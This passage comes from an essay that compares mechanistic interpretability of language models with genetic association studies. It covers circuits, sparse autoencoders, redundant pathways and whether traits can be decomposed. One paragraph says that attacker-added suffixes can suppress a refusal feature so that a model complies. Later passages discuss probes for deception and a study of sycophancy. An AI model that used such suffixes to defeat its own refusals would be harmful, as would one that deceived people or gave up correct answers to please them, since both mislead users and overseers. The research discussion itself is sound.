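During the test, the model processes the rest of the prompt normally, so a kept attention component can retrieve information that thousands of components computed at earlier words. The result for Mistral therefore does not show that two components alone explain what it writes. The last column counts the components found by tracing each contributing component back to those that drive it. This gives about 11,000 for Mistral, and the tracing does not follow attention back to earlier positions. The search also requires the answer in advance, and Oskin tested only predictions to which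 the model gave a probability of at least 0.3. For Qwen2.5 the search failed almost half the time, so the median of two covers only the cases in which the search worked.

The sufficient sets also mostly differ from one prediction to the next. Depending on the model, 79% to 100% of the components in these sets appeared in only one set, and a different set can sometimes produce the same token. Similarly, a doctor may trace one patient's anaemia to a single broken gene, although thousands of genes affect haemoglobin in the population. Oskin's result shows that one prediction can have a small circuit, but not that a general behaviour such as refusing harmful requests has one.

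Oskin also tested this understanding of components by building one. Working from the weights alone, Oskin rewrote one spare unit in the model so that a chosen word would make a second chosen word likely to follow. In the best version, 75% of attempts put the second word in the model's top ten predictions in the right place, without making it more likely elsewhere or reducing general accuracy much. Being able to add a working part is good evidence of understanding parts of that kind, but weaker evidence of understanding the parts that training produced.

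### A mechanism for in-context learning

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, came much closer to a full mechanism, in a far simpler model. Their two-layer transformer read sequences of ten symbols. A Markov chain generated each sequence, so the probability of the next symbol depended only on the current one. The model had to estimate these probabilities from the sequence itself.

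The model learned to do this in different ways depending on how many chains it was trained on. With few chains, it memorised them all and used the sequence to identify the chain that produced it. With more than about 94, it learned to use what had followed the current symbol earlier in the sequence, which also worked on new chains. In each case it could rely on single symbols or on pairs of neighbouring symbols, so there were four strategies.

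To find the circuit for each strategy, Gibson and colleagues drew the model as a graph with 23 connections. For each connection, they replaced what passed along it with its average over 512 sequences and measured how much the predictions changed. They then cut all the unimportant connections at once and adjusted the remaining circuit by adding or removing connections one at a time. In the models they used to find the circuits, the reduced versions kept much of the original performance. Cutting any remaining connection made the predictions worse, and restoring any of the cut ones helped little.

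In the circuit for the general method that uses pairs, the first attention layer records at each position which symbol came before. The second layer finds the positions where that earlier symbol matches the current one and reads the symbols at those positions. If the current symbol is 3 and most earlier 3s were followed by a 7, the model predicts 7. In the memorising version, the second layer instead averages information about all the pairs into one list of numbers, a "task vector" that identifies the chain. The last part of the network combines this vector with the current symbol to predict the next one.

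Patching confirmed what the task vector does. When the researchers took the vector from a sequence produced by chain B and inserted it while the model processed a sequence from chain A, the model predicted according to chain B. This worked even in models trained on 64 or 128 chains, where the memorising circuit reproduced the model's behaviour poorly and adding connections to it helped only a little. Researchers can therefore be right about what one part does and still miss other parts that matter.

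They also used their account to change how the model learned. They thought that the memorising and general circuits competed during training, and that whichever became useful first would win. If so, slowing the general circuit should let the model memorise more chains before it switched. When they slowed it, the threshold of 94 roughly doubled. Telling the model which chain it was reading made memorising easier and raised the threshold about tenfold. Their account is an explanation by both Woodward's standard and the mechanists'. No GWAS has produced a comparable one, but the model is tiny and its task has ten symbols and no language.

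### Sparse autoencoders and known units

Most neurons in ordinary language models respond to many unrelated things, which makes them awkward units of analysis. The idea that a network can spread one concept over many units dates back to work by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues in 1986, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*. A more recent hypothesis, superposition, is that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own pattern of activity across many neurons. This can work if only a few features are active at once.

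A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that tries to recover those features. It takes the activations from one point in the model and computes a score for each of thousands of candidate features. It keeps only the highest few scores and sets the rest to zero. It then rebuilds the activations by adding up the patterns of the remaining features:

activations ≈ s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + … + s_k d_k

Each s is a score, each d is the fixed pattern for one feature, and k is the number of features kept. Training adjusts the patterns to make the rebuilt activations as accurate as possible. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature and try to name it, for example "past tense".

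Nobody knows the true features of an ordinary language model, so it is hard to tell whether an autoencoder has found them. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) presents a model whose units are known. The five-layer model was trained on simple children's stories. Only eight of the 8,192 feed-forward neurons in each layer can be active for any token, so each neuron has to specialise.

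To check that the neurons had specialised, the researchers asked a language model to describe 100 of them from the texts that activated each most strongly, then to use the descriptions to pick out new texts that would also activate them. It was right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons from an ordinary model that predicted text equally well and 50% for guessing. The circuits were also small. The model completes "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to" with "eat", at a probability of 0.98. Eleven neurons alone gave 95% of that probability, and switching them off reduced it to about a fifth. One of the eleven responded to hunger, and forcing it to a strongly negative value made "eat" much less likely and verbs such as "spin" more likely. On 14 of 15 further prompts, the search reached 95% with at most 50 neurons, and the median was 12.

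Korznikov and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of one layer whose 8,192 true patterns were known. They gave it as many features as there were patterns and let it use exactly eight at a time. They matched each true pattern to the closest learned one and measured their cosine similarity, which is 1 for patterns pointing in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was only 0.465, although the autoencoder rebuilt the layer's output with a normalised error of 0.038.

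An autoencoder can therefore reproduce activations accurately from the wrong parts, so prediction without mechanism can occur even in one of the main tools for finding mechanisms. A transcoder has a similar design but receives the layer's input and has to predict its output, so it must reproduce what the layer does instead of only summarising the result. It did better, with an average similarity of 0.709 and an error of 0.01. Changing the number of features kept, or the rule for choosing them, left the autoencoder between 0.365 and 0.469, and the transcoder scored higher every time.

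Autoencoders face a harder task in a commercial model, because nobody knows how many features they should be trained to find. They also split or merge features and find different ones when training starts from different random numbers, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists among their known problems. However, a model trained on children's stories may not be a good guide to how autoencoders perform elsewhere, and a feature that only roughly matches the true one can still be useful for steering.

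Korznikov and colleagues also showed how mixed-up neurons could arise. They trained an ordinary layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers with 8,192. Each neuron in the smaller layer drew most of its activity from about 150 of the larger layer's neurons. One combined neurons for parts of the body, expressions of time, and the words that follow "they" and "together". If large language models compress features in this way, ablating one of their neurons resembles deleting a small piece from each of 150 genes.

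### Interventions that work by the wrong route

An intervention can put a model into a state that it would never enter by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows with simple geometry how easily this happens. Suppose a model has two activations that lie within a circle of radius 1 on every natural input. One prompt gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Combining the first activation from the first prompt with the second activation from the other gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the circle. Grant and colleagues found such departures from natural activations with three common methods, including steering by average differences and sparse autoencoders.

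An intervention can put a model in an unnatural state. Often this is harmless, because the difference doesn't affect later layers. But an unnatural state may activate a route through the network that the model never normally uses. If that route happens to give the expected answer, the experiment will seem to confirm a false account of the mechanism.

Liu and Chen (2026) tested for this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by adding hidden pathways of this kind to four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, but an intervention that pushed activations out of their normal range could switch them on. By turning the pathways off again, they could see which successful interventions had depended on them.

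The risk was greatest for a method that trains a program to find a direction in the activations that changes the answer as intended. In a task that required the model to choose "he" or "she", 81% to 100% of this method's successes came mainly through planted pathways when those pathways were of a kind that shows up in single neurons. This makes sense, because the method rewards any direction that produces the intended change.

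One safeguard is to reject interventions that take activations too far from normal. The software library described in *reward-lens* (2026) flags patched activations that are unusually far from the model's ordinary ones. But Liu and Chen found that the measure it uses gave inconsistent results. By two other measures of distance, the misleading interventions in the "he" or "she" task were closer to normal than the genuine ones. A better test was to hold all later neurons within their natural ranges and check whether the answer stayed the same. This worked well when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but was much less reliable when only the combination of their values was unusual.

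The problem seems rarer in the original models, which had no planted pathways. At most 0.8% of successful interventions on GPT-2 and two Pythia models depended on neurons outside their normal range. In one test of verb agreement on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, about 30% of successes depended on such neurons, but Liu and Chen had barred the method from using the genuine signal in that test. Their check could also miss pathways that keep every neuron within its normal range.

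The same worry applies to Oskin's small sets, since setting nearly everything at one position to zero puts the model in a very strange state. Oskin therefore repeated a version of the search, replacing the removed components with an estimate of what they routinely contribute. The median set had 18 components, compared with 16 when the same search used zeros, so the small sizes don't seem to result from zeroing.

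### Results that depend on the prompt

A circuit that works on one sentence may fail on another. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found a separate circuit in GPT-2 for each of many sentences testing subject-verb agreement. In one pair of sentences, patching each sentence's own circuit moved the answer in the intended direction, by 0.336 for the first and 0.072 for the second. Patching the first sentence's circuit on the second sentence moved the answer the wrong way, by 0.224. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews work that similarly found systematically different circuits for different wordings of one task.

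Other circuits carry over better. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) also studied subject-verb agreement, and found a circuit that controlled it across several sentence patterns and with 36 new pairs of verbs. Activations taken from one pattern generally worked in another, although those from the simplest pattern did not work in the more complex ones. The circuit kept working after most changes to the sentences, but not when an adverb was added before the verb.

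This resembles the way polygenic scores lose accuracy in people of other ancestries. Interventions don't prevent the problem in models, but a researcher can write a sentence with an adverb and find out within seconds whether the circuit still works.

### Parts that matter for unknown reasons

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, recommends combining several kinds of evidence for a circuit. Patching should restore the behaviour, ablation should destroy it, a simpler replacement should preserve it, and the effect should hold on new examples. The replacement test is perhaps the most demanding, because building a replacement requires a claim about what the circuit computes. A part can pass the other three tests even if nobody understands its role.

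Oskin tried to work out the roles of components from the words they help to predict. This gave coherent descriptions of nearly half of the components in the main model, such as those that promote first names or units of measurement. The descriptions had some predictive value, since deleting a component usually weakened a prediction more if the component had a larger share in it (a correlation of 0.60). But the method rarely worked for components in the early layers, because they act mostly through other components.

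One of Oskin's examples shows how much can remain unclear. In a passage about the footballer Franck Ribéry, the model continues "When everything is going well then you just" with "have". Eighteen components are enough to produce that word. Removing just one of them, an attention channel in an early layer, from the full model changes the prediction. This channel acts through a unit in layer ten, which drives a unit in layer eleven that strongly promotes "have". The last step is easy to understand, but the early channel responds most to "national" and "cor", and the tokens it promotes are "cy", "sh" and "interpreter". Oskin's experiment establishes that the prediction depends on this channel and shows which units it acts through, but nothing in the channel's description suggests what it contributes to a sentence about football.

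## When a widely distributed trait resists decomposition

A trait can depend on a huge number of parts and still be easy to explain. Each grain adds very little to a sandpile's weight, but the total is just the sum of the grains' weights. So the thousands of variants behind height do not by themselves show that height will resist decomposition, and the same is true of the many components behind a language model's refusals. Whether a trait resists decomposition depends more on how its parts combine and whether they form groups that researchers can study separately.

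### Sums, clocks and rooms

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts the sandpile with a mantle clock, which works only if each part is in the right place and moves at the right time. The philosopher William Wimsatt gives four conditions that a property must meet to be a mere aggregate, like the sandpile's weight. Rearranging the parts, or swapping them for similar ones, must leave the property unchanged. Adding or removing parts may change its amount but not its kind. Dividing the system and putting it back together must not change the property. The parts must neither help nor hinder one another in producing it.

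Very few properties meet all four conditions, and some only seem to. If three amplifiers in a row multiply a signal by 2, 3 and 4, the total gain is 24 in any order. But if an engineer wires some of them side by side, the total gain depends on which amplifier goes where. It looked like an aggregate only because every rearrangement had kept the amplifiers in a row.

A system that fails the conditions can still be explained. An electronic oscillator fails them, since none of its parts oscillates alone, yet an engineer can calculate its frequency from the properties of the parts and how they are connected. Wimsatt considers this normal for a mechanism. Systems that the biologist Richard Levins called "evolved" are harder to explain. Their subsystems developed together, and it may be unclear what those subsystems are. Trained networks probably belong in this group, because training adjusts all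 the weights together and nobody assigns functions to the parts.

In 1962 Herbert Simon gave a reason for optimism. He thought most complex systems in nature are nearly decomposable, meaning that parts interact strongly within their own group and only weakly with parts in other groups. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls. Thick inner walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, after a few hours the cubicles in each room will be about equally warm, but the rooms will still differ. After a few days the whole building will be at nearly the same temperature.

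Over a few hours, someone can study one room as if the others did not exist. Over a few days, they need only the average temperature of each room. With ten rooms of ten cubicles each, that leaves 45 pairs of rooms to consider instead of 4,950 pairs of cubicles. Simon conceded that people may find such systems everywhere partly because they fail to notice or understand systems that can't be broken down this way.

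In *Discovering Complexity*, Bechtel and Richardson (1993) treat decomposition and localisation, which assigns each function to a particular structure, as rules of thumb that can fail. Both rely on the assumption that nature is largely decomposable and hierarchical, which is sometimes false. Localisation can also go wrong in systems that do have distinct parts. For example, removing a resistor may make a radio howl, but this does not show that the resistor's function is to suppress howling.

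Another objection, from *Simon on complexity* (2013), is that Simon's early account left out non-linear causes. In a turbulent fluid, tiny differences grow into large ones, so a weak link between two groups may not stay negligible. This is a good reason to doubt long-range predictions but a weaker one to doubt explanations. The Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, consists of three short equations. Anyone who knows them can say exactly how the system works, although nobody can predict it far ahead. A polygenic score, by contrast, can predict a trait without explaining how the trait arises.

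### Three functions of 20 bits

A machine reads 20 random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and produces an output. Three such machines show how different "distributed" traits can be.

The first machine adds up its 20 bits. Each bit has a variance of 1/4 and the sum has a variance of 5, so each bit explains 5% of the variance. A GWAS of this machine would find all 20 causes, and a polygenic score built from them would predict the output perfectly and fully describe the rule.

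The second machine computes parity. It outputs 1 if the number of 1s is odd and 0 if it is even. Someone who knows any 19 of the bits still has only a 50% chance of guessing the output, because the remaining bit decides it. A study that tested the bits one by one would therefore find nothing, however large it was. Yet a single short rule explains every output, and the machine could be very simple. It could read the bits in order, starting at "even" and switching between "even" and "odd" at each 1. An experimenter would also quickly discover that every bit matters, because flipping any one of them always reverses the output.

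The third machine has a table with an entry for each of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible inputs, and somebody filled in the entries by tossing a coin. Such a table almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself, because there are far more tables than short descriptions. Fewer than one table in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than the table. An engineer could explain how the machine looks up an entry, but nothing explains why one input gives 1 and the next gives 0.

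| | Sum | Parity | Random table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance that one bit explains | 5% | 0% | about 0.0001% |
| Variance that any ten bits explain | 50% | 0% | about 0.1% |
| Variance that any 19 bits explain | 95% | 0% | about 50% |
| Effect of flipping one bit | changes the sum by 1 | always reverses the output | reverses it about half the time |
| Shortest full description | one sentence | one sentence | about a million entries |

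Only the random table cannot be explained at all. A search for associations will not uncover parity, but experiments or a good guess at the rule will immediately reveal it.

Height cannot be much like parity, because polygenic scores predict height by adding up the effects of separate variants, and a sum like that would predict nothing about parity. Language models as a whole cannot be random tables, because they do well on inputs they have never seen, and knowing every other entry in a random table doesn't help predict the next one. Darade and Thorat's small arithmetic models got nearly all new combinations right, so they must use something much shorter than a list of answers.

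Some of the information in a model is arbitrary. No rule leads from a footballer's name to his date of birth, so a model has to store such facts more or less one at a time. An explanation can describe how the model stores and retrieves them, but perhaps little else. Other behaviours can be described much more briefly than by listing every case, but even their shortest description is far too long for a person to follow. Nobody knows how much of a large model's behaviour is of this kind.

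### Parts that work only in combination

Parts interact when the effect of one depends on what the others are doing, and parity is the extreme case. Interaction is common in biology. In Wimsatt's example, haemoglobin's four subunits take up and release oxygen more efficiently together than they would as separate molecules. Biologists can still explain how haemoglobin works, even though its subunits interact.

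Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, collect similar cases from language models. When Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates that the answer is about 92. Another uses only the final digits to compute that the answer ends in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is correct. Neither pathway determines the answer alone, so blocking either one could make it wrong. A researcher who added up the two effects might then attribute 200% of the model's accuracy to the pathways.

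In a more elaborate case, Sheridan Feucht and colleagues found in 2026 that Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, uses the same 28 neurons for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes eight months after June. The model treats June as 6 and adds 8 to get 14, which later layers convert to February. The neurons represent the sum as positions on several circles, which repeat after 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps. On the circle of 5, the number 14 has the same position as 4, 9 and 19. The circle of 20 separates these four but not 14 from 34, and only the circles together identify the number.

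These interactions would confuse anybody who studied the parts one at a time, but each takes only a few sentences to describe because it follows a regular pattern. Twenty parts form 190 pairs, 1,140 triples, and over a million groups of all sizes. If each group had its own unrelated effect, the result would be another random table. Interaction is therefore a reason to test parts in combination, and a reason to give up only if the combinations follow no pattern.

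### Backup parts and rival circuits

Redundant parts cause a different problem. Suppose a behaviour can run along any of three routes. One needs parts 1 and 2, another needs parts 2 and 3, and the last needs parts 3 and 4. Removing any single part leaves at least one route open, so a researcher who removes parts one at a time will conclude that none of them matters. Removing parts 1 and 3, 2 and 3, or 2 and 4 together stops the behaviour. Each route is also a smallest circuit that can produce the behaviour, so there is no single circuit for the researcher to identify.

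Real models have such spare parts. Given a sentence in which John and Mary go to a shop and John gives a drink to someone, GPT-2 should continue with "Mary". Some attention heads copy the name into the prediction. If a researcher suppresses one of them, heads in later layers increase their contribution. Thomas McGrath and colleagues named this the hydra effect in 2023, after the monster that grew new heads.

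Suppose that a head normally adds 4 to the score for "Mary", and that removing it makes its backup heads add 3. The researcher will measure a loss of 1 and underestimate the head's ordinary contribution by three quarters. To avoid this, the researcher can hold the later heads at their usual values while removing the first, or remove the head together with its backups. Backups can be found in principle, but a thorough search takes a lot of computation, because even the smallest GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples.

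Spare parts also help explain why searches for a circuit can return different answers. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* studies this with a simple copying task. If a prompt contains A B C D and later A B C again, the model should predict D. The researchers drew the words either from one of four frequency ranges in the training text or from a mixture of all four. They ran the search three times for each of these five conditions in five models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and obtained 75 circuits.

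In the largest model, two circuits for words from the same frequency range shared only 38.5% of their combined connections, and two from different ranges shared 36.6%. Yet the connections that appeared in only one range's circuit helped with the other ranges 81% to 97% as much as with their own. The low overlap could therefore easily be misread as evidence that the model copies rare words by one mechanism and common words by another. In every model except the smallest, the connections that most conditions shared were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

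The rival circuits probably differ because the search program has to drop some of several redundant connections, and tiny differences in the data determine which ones. The same tests can detect a real difference, as they did in small models trained to follow two separate rules, but they could still miss differences inside a component or between positions in the prompt. Within those limits, the circuits look like different partial descriptions of one mechanism.

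A circuit's apparent accuracy also depends on how researchers test it. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including connections that the search rejected. Keeping the rejected connections raised the apparent accuracy of some circuits by as much as 85 percentage points, which made it hard to tell what the selected connections could do alone.

Other rivals seem to be separate routes to the same behaviour. Queloz and Beckmann describe an experiment in which Chen and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for a circuit twenty times, penalising reuse of connections from circuits they had already found. They found several sufficient circuits with little overlap. Three connections at first seemed to form a common core, but when the researchers excluded any one of them, they found another route through the rest of the model.

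Queloz and Beckmann warn against what they call the localisation fallacy, in which researchers find a reliable circuit for a task, later see the model do the task without it, and conclude that the model must be guessing. The model may be using another reliable circuit. Including several circuits makes an explanation longer, but no less an explanation. Similarly, aviation engineers describe all of an aircraft's hydraulic systems, including those that only take over when another fails.

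Rival explanations are most troubling when no available test can separate them. In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained very small networks on logical functions and checked every candidate explanation. Many different circuits reproduced the behaviour without error. A single circuit could have several interpretations, and a single network could match several algorithms, all of which passed the usual tests. More demanding tests would probably rule some of them out. If two explanations predict the same result for every possible intervention, an interventionist has no reason to treat them as different. If their predictions differ only for interventions that nobody has tried, the evidence needed to choose between them is missing.

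### Features that share neurons

Superposition makes even the choice of parts difficult, because features share neurons. The mildest version of this problem has an exact solution. Suppose one neuron's activation is x + y and another's is x − y, where x measures how French a text is and y measures how angry it is. Both neurons respond to both properties, so neither can be interpreted alone. But half the sum of the two activations is x, and half the difference is y. This is a change of basis, which leaves the model unchanged but describes it in terms that are easier to interpret.

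True superposition is harder because there are more features than neurons. With two neurons, three features can point in three directions 120° apart:

(1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2)

If only the first feature is active, the activations are (1, 0). Multiplying them by each direction and adding up gives 1 for the first feature and −½ for the other two, so we can tell which one is active. If all three are equally active, their patterns cancel and the activations are (0, 0), exactly as if none were active, so no change of basis can distinguish the two cases. Recovering the features works only if few of them are active at once, which sparse autoencoders assume. Where that assumption fails, the information is no longer in those two neurons, so neither researchers nor the model's later layers can recover it from them.

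Imperfect features can still support an explanation. In a case that Queloz and Beckmann discuss, researchers at Anthropic described a patient to Claude 3.5 Haiku who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure and pain under the ribs, and asked which other symptom to check for. Claude suggested visual disturbances, a sign of pre-eclampsia, which is a dangerous complication of pregnancy. It could have reached this answer through a direct association between words or by first identifying the disease. The researchers found features for pre-eclampsia active between the question and the answer. When they suppressed these features, Claude instead suggested decreased appetite, a sign of the rival diagnosis of gallbladder or bile-duct trouble.

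This is good evidence that the answer depended on a representation of the disease. The pre-eclampsia feature was a group of related features that the researchers had put together, and their diagram left part of the computation in unexplained error terms. Other researchers might have grouped the features differently, but this grouping led to a correct prediction about an intervention.

### The cost of the smallest circuit

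The largest model in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* has 80,581 connections, so it has 2 to the power of 80,581 possible circuits, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Because nobody can test them all, the search program starts from the full model and removes connections one at a time if doing so hardly changes the output. Selecting the settings and finding the circuits took about 736 hours on graphics processors, even though the models are tiny by current standards. The program may also return a circuit larger than necessary, because an early removal can rule out a better combination later.

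Faster computers would not fully solve this. In the example with three routes, stopping the behaviour with the fewest removals means finding the smallest set of parts that includes a part of every route. This is the hitting set problem, which is NP-hard, so no method can solve every case quickly unless P = NP, which nearly all experts doubt. A network can be built with any list of routes, so the same limit applies to any general method for finding the smallest set of critical parts in a network.

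This worst-case result does not show that the search is hard for trained networks, which may well have regularities that make it easier. An explanation also does not require the smallest circuit. A mechanic can explain how an engine works without proving that no engine with fewer parts would run. The result is more serious for anyone who wants a guarantee, for instance that a model has no further route to some dangerous behaviour, because ruling out all other routes may be impossible in practice even though finding one may be easy.

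### Divorce and the level of explanation

In describing these difficulties, we have assumed that there is one thing to explain. The psychologist Eric Turkheimer doubts this for many human traits, and divorce is his standard example. Divorce is about as heritable as depression. In *Weak Genetic Explanation 17 Years Later* (2015), Turkheimer calls this a weak genetic explanation, meaning only that people with more similar genes tend to have more similar lives. He thinks that weak explanations are available for every human trait and provide no information about mechanism. Huntington's disease has a strong explanation, because geneticists can trace it to a known biological cause that works in much the same way whatever the person's circumstances.

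Turkheimer thinks divorce will never have a strong genetic explanation. An event is a divorce because of a marriage, a quarrel and a court, none of which exists at the level of DNA. He compares the search for its genetic mechanism to sorting DVDs into dramas and comedies by looking at the dots on the discs under a microscope. With enough discs, some patterns of dots will correlate with comedy, but the correlations will never lead to a theory because comedy is not a property of dots.

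In a later essay, Turkheimer describes a toy in which balls bounce down through rows of pins and collect in bins. The balls in the fifth bin have nothing in common except where they ended up, whereas mumps patients all carry the same virus. Turkheimer concludes that complex differences between people generally do not have causes.

A reader of the essay objected that this does not follow, because a cause whose effect gets lost among thousands of others is still a cause. Woodward's account supports the objection. If moving a pin changes a ball's chance of landing in the fifth bin, the pin is a cause of where balls land. Turkheimer's examples show only that the cases may share no cause worth looking for. This is still a serious problem for anyone who hopes to find *the* mechanism of divorce.

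Another reader mentioned a study in which social support and childhood maltreatment together explained 40% of the variation in depression, compared with 3% for genes. The reader inferred that some parts of the network are influential enough to count as causes. If so, depression has large causes at the social level, where Turkheimer would expect to find them. But a factor can explain variation without causing it, and depression may also affect how much support people get or what they remember of childhood.

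Geneticists disagree about which traits resist decomposition. In Genetics and Human Agency's *Visscher et al on psychiatric genetics*, Turkheimer replies to Peter Visscher and colleagues, who had been optimistic that larger studies would reveal the biology of schizophrenia and depression. He suggests replacing the name of the disorder with "marital status" to see whether talk of causal variants still makes sense. The test is useful, but it cannot show that schizophrenia is like divorce, because the same sentences would sound reasonable with "Huntington's disease" substituted. The variants identified for height explained about 10% of its variation at the time and now explain 40%, so the optimists were right about prediction. Work on the *C4* genes has also produced one piece of mechanism for schizophrenia, while no one has found any for divorce.

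The DVD comparison has a weakness that matters for AI. Turkheimer points out that one can find out whether a DVD is a comedy by playing it. The equivalent for a genome is a human life, which takes decades and which nobody can stop halfway to look inside. A researcher with a language model can run it and stop after any layer to inspect the computation. If a trait such as deceptiveness takes shape only at a later stage, the researcher can look for it there.

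### Is "deceptive" a label like "divorced"?

A trait counts as a single thing to look for if one direction in a model's activations controls it in every situation. If different situations involve different directions, there may be no single thing to find, and the trait's label may be only a convenient summary of unrelated behaviours.

Refusal seems relatively unified. Queloz and Beckmann cite work from 2024 and 2026 on suffixes that attackers add to dangerous prompts. These suffixes can suppress a feature that normally triggers refusal, and the model then complies. Refusal of many different requests evidently depends on a shared feature, at least in the models studied, but identifying that feature does not explain how the models recognise danger.

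Deception looks less unified, since probes trained on one kind of deception often fail on others. The word may cover several different things, or the probes may be at fault, since their results also depend heavily on the wording of their training prompts. Yoo and Skapars needed 8 to 15 combinations of activations to transfer a probe from role-play to other kinds of deception. That is more than one direction, but far fewer than the thousands of activations available.

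The success of von Klinski and colleagues' new probe suggests that models may have a fairly general representation of whether an answer is true. But deception also requires a listener and an aim, and a person can deceive with true statements, so the ingredients of deception may each be unified even if deception is not. None of these probe results shows what controls the behaviour. To find out, a researcher would have to test whether changing a direction found in one kind of deception makes the other kinds rarer.

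The same experiment could be run on sycophancy. Blandfort and Pawar measured one form of it, giving up a correct answer when the user objects. People also use the word for praising a bad poem and for adopting the user's politics. Steering against the first behaviour might reduce all three, which would be evidence that they share a component. It might equally make the model less likely to give up its arithmetic answers without changing the other two behaviours, and a developer would then need a separate explanation and remedy for each.

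A model can also have only some of the abilities that a single label covers. In 2025 Marina Mancoridis and colleagues asked GPT-4o to explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, which it did correctly. When it had to complete a poem in that scheme, it rhymed "out" with "soft". Asked whether the two words rhyme, it correctly said no. We would expect a person who can explain a rhyme scheme to be able to follow it and check it too, and "understands rhyme" is a useful label because these abilities usually go together. GPT-4o could explain the scheme and check the rhyme, but it lacked the ability to follow the scheme, or failed to use it.

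### The case against mechanistic interpretability

Doubts like these underlie a wider dispute about whether to study the insides of models at all. In March 2025 Google DeepMind announced that it was giving less priority to sparse autoencoders. In April Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay in which he called for more work on interpretability and hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. In May Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) took the other side in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, writing that years of effort had failed to provide insight into how AI behaves and blaming "a flawed foundational assumption".

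The charge is most plausible if the assumption is that a large model must contain a modest number of parts with separate jobs. Some systems are nearly decomposable, but training doesn't have to produce one. Developers use neural networks largely for tasks that nobody could reduce to a short list of rules, so it would be a little surprising if the trained network contained such a list. The record in 2025 also gave the charge some support, since most of the detailed successes involved small models or single prompts.

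The claim that the whole field has "failed to provide insight" is too strong, and more so now than in 2025. The addition circuit in Llama-3.1-8B works on many kinds of question in a model of practical size. Queloz and Beckmann describe a case that counters the claim more directly, because behavioural tests had led to the wrong conclusion. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network to predict the turns of Manhattan taxis. It nearly always chose legal turns, but it did badly when the researchers forced it to make detours, and its mistakes implied streets that could not exist. The researchers concluded that it was very far from having learned the true street map.

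In 2026, Beckmann, Queloz and a colleague looked inside the network and recovered a faithful map of Manhattan. The errors came from a later step. On long or diverted journeys, the network marked its position on the map too weakly, noise built up, and it sometimes acted as if it were at a different intersection. It needed only a better way of tracking its position, whereas a network without a map would need to learn one. The behavioural tests had measured the failures correctly but could not distinguish poor position tracking from a missing map.

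The taxi network is small and does one thing, so the case does not show that anyone will be able to explain a leading commercial model in full. Hendrycks and Hiscott may be right that nobody will, but researchers can explain important parts of a system without explaining all of it, as physiologists do with the human body.

### Telling hard from impossible

If researchers have tried for years to decompose a behaviour without success, they can check a few things to decide whether to keep trying.

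Researchers can test whether the behaviour is regular on new inputs. If a model handles thousands of cases it has never seen, there is some rule to find, even if it is complicated. If the model has to learn each case separately and none helps with any other, the behaviour is like a table of random entries, and there is no rule to find beyond the list of cases.

Researchers can also look for nearly separate groups of parts by replacing everything one group sends to the rest of the model with a short summary. In Simon's building, the average temperature of a room is such a summary. If the model behaves as before, the rest of it does not depend on the details inside the group, and different researchers can study different groups. If the behaviour changes, they learn less, because there are many ways to divide a model and they may have picked a bad one. They would have to show that every division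 fails before calling the system indivisible, and nobody has a practical way to do that for a large network.

When several accounts fit the evidence equally well, it matters whether any experiment could distinguish them and whether anyone can run it. If a label covers unrelated cases, further work on the parts will not unite them. Researchers can instead split the label into narrower traits and try to decompose those, or explain it at a level where the cases have something in common, as a sociologist would with divorce.

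Finally, a correct explanation of a behaviour may be too long for people to understand. It might run to ten million lines, each of them clear, and a computer could check it against the model, but no person could hold enough of it in mind to answer a question about the behaviour. Dividing a system into parts, like Simon's rooms, helps only if there are few enough parts or if they form larger groups. Otherwise, people will not understand the behaviour, even though it has a mechanism and a decomposition, unless someone finds a shorter description that is accurate enough for the question at hand.

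## When prediction without a mechanism is enough

If the argument from genetics is right, AI researchers will get better at predicting what models do without learning how the models do it. How much that matters depends on what people use the predictions for. In medicine, for example, a doctor can sensibly use a polygenic score to decide whom to examine, but not what to change in a patient.

### Screening and treatment

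Suppose 500 of 10,000 people have an early-stage disease that a scan can detect, and a polygenic score explains 10% of the variance in liability to the disease. A clinic that can afford 1,000 scans would find about 125 of the 500 cases by scanning the people with the highest scores, compared with about 50 if it chose people at random. It doesn't need to know how any of the variants act. A variant that is merely inherited along with a harmful one nearby, or that reflects the family someone grew up in, is just as useful for choosing whom to scan, provided the patients resemble the people in the original study. Everyone chosen is then scanned, so doctors don't treat anyone based on the score alone.

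Unlike prediction, treatment involves changing something. Altering a variant won't help the patient if it only marks a nearby causal variant. The doctor needs a causal target, but the success of drug programmes with genetic support suggests that the full mechanism isn't necessarily needed.

People who know the mechanism have more ways to intervene. In the imaginary society that mistreats red-haired children, a school could do a good job of choosing children for extra lessons by using the variants for hair colour. Somebody who knew why these children did badly could also campaign against the mistreatment or give the children hair dye. Neither remedy involves DNA, and a GWAS of test scores would not point to either one.

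### Ranking models and screening their outputs

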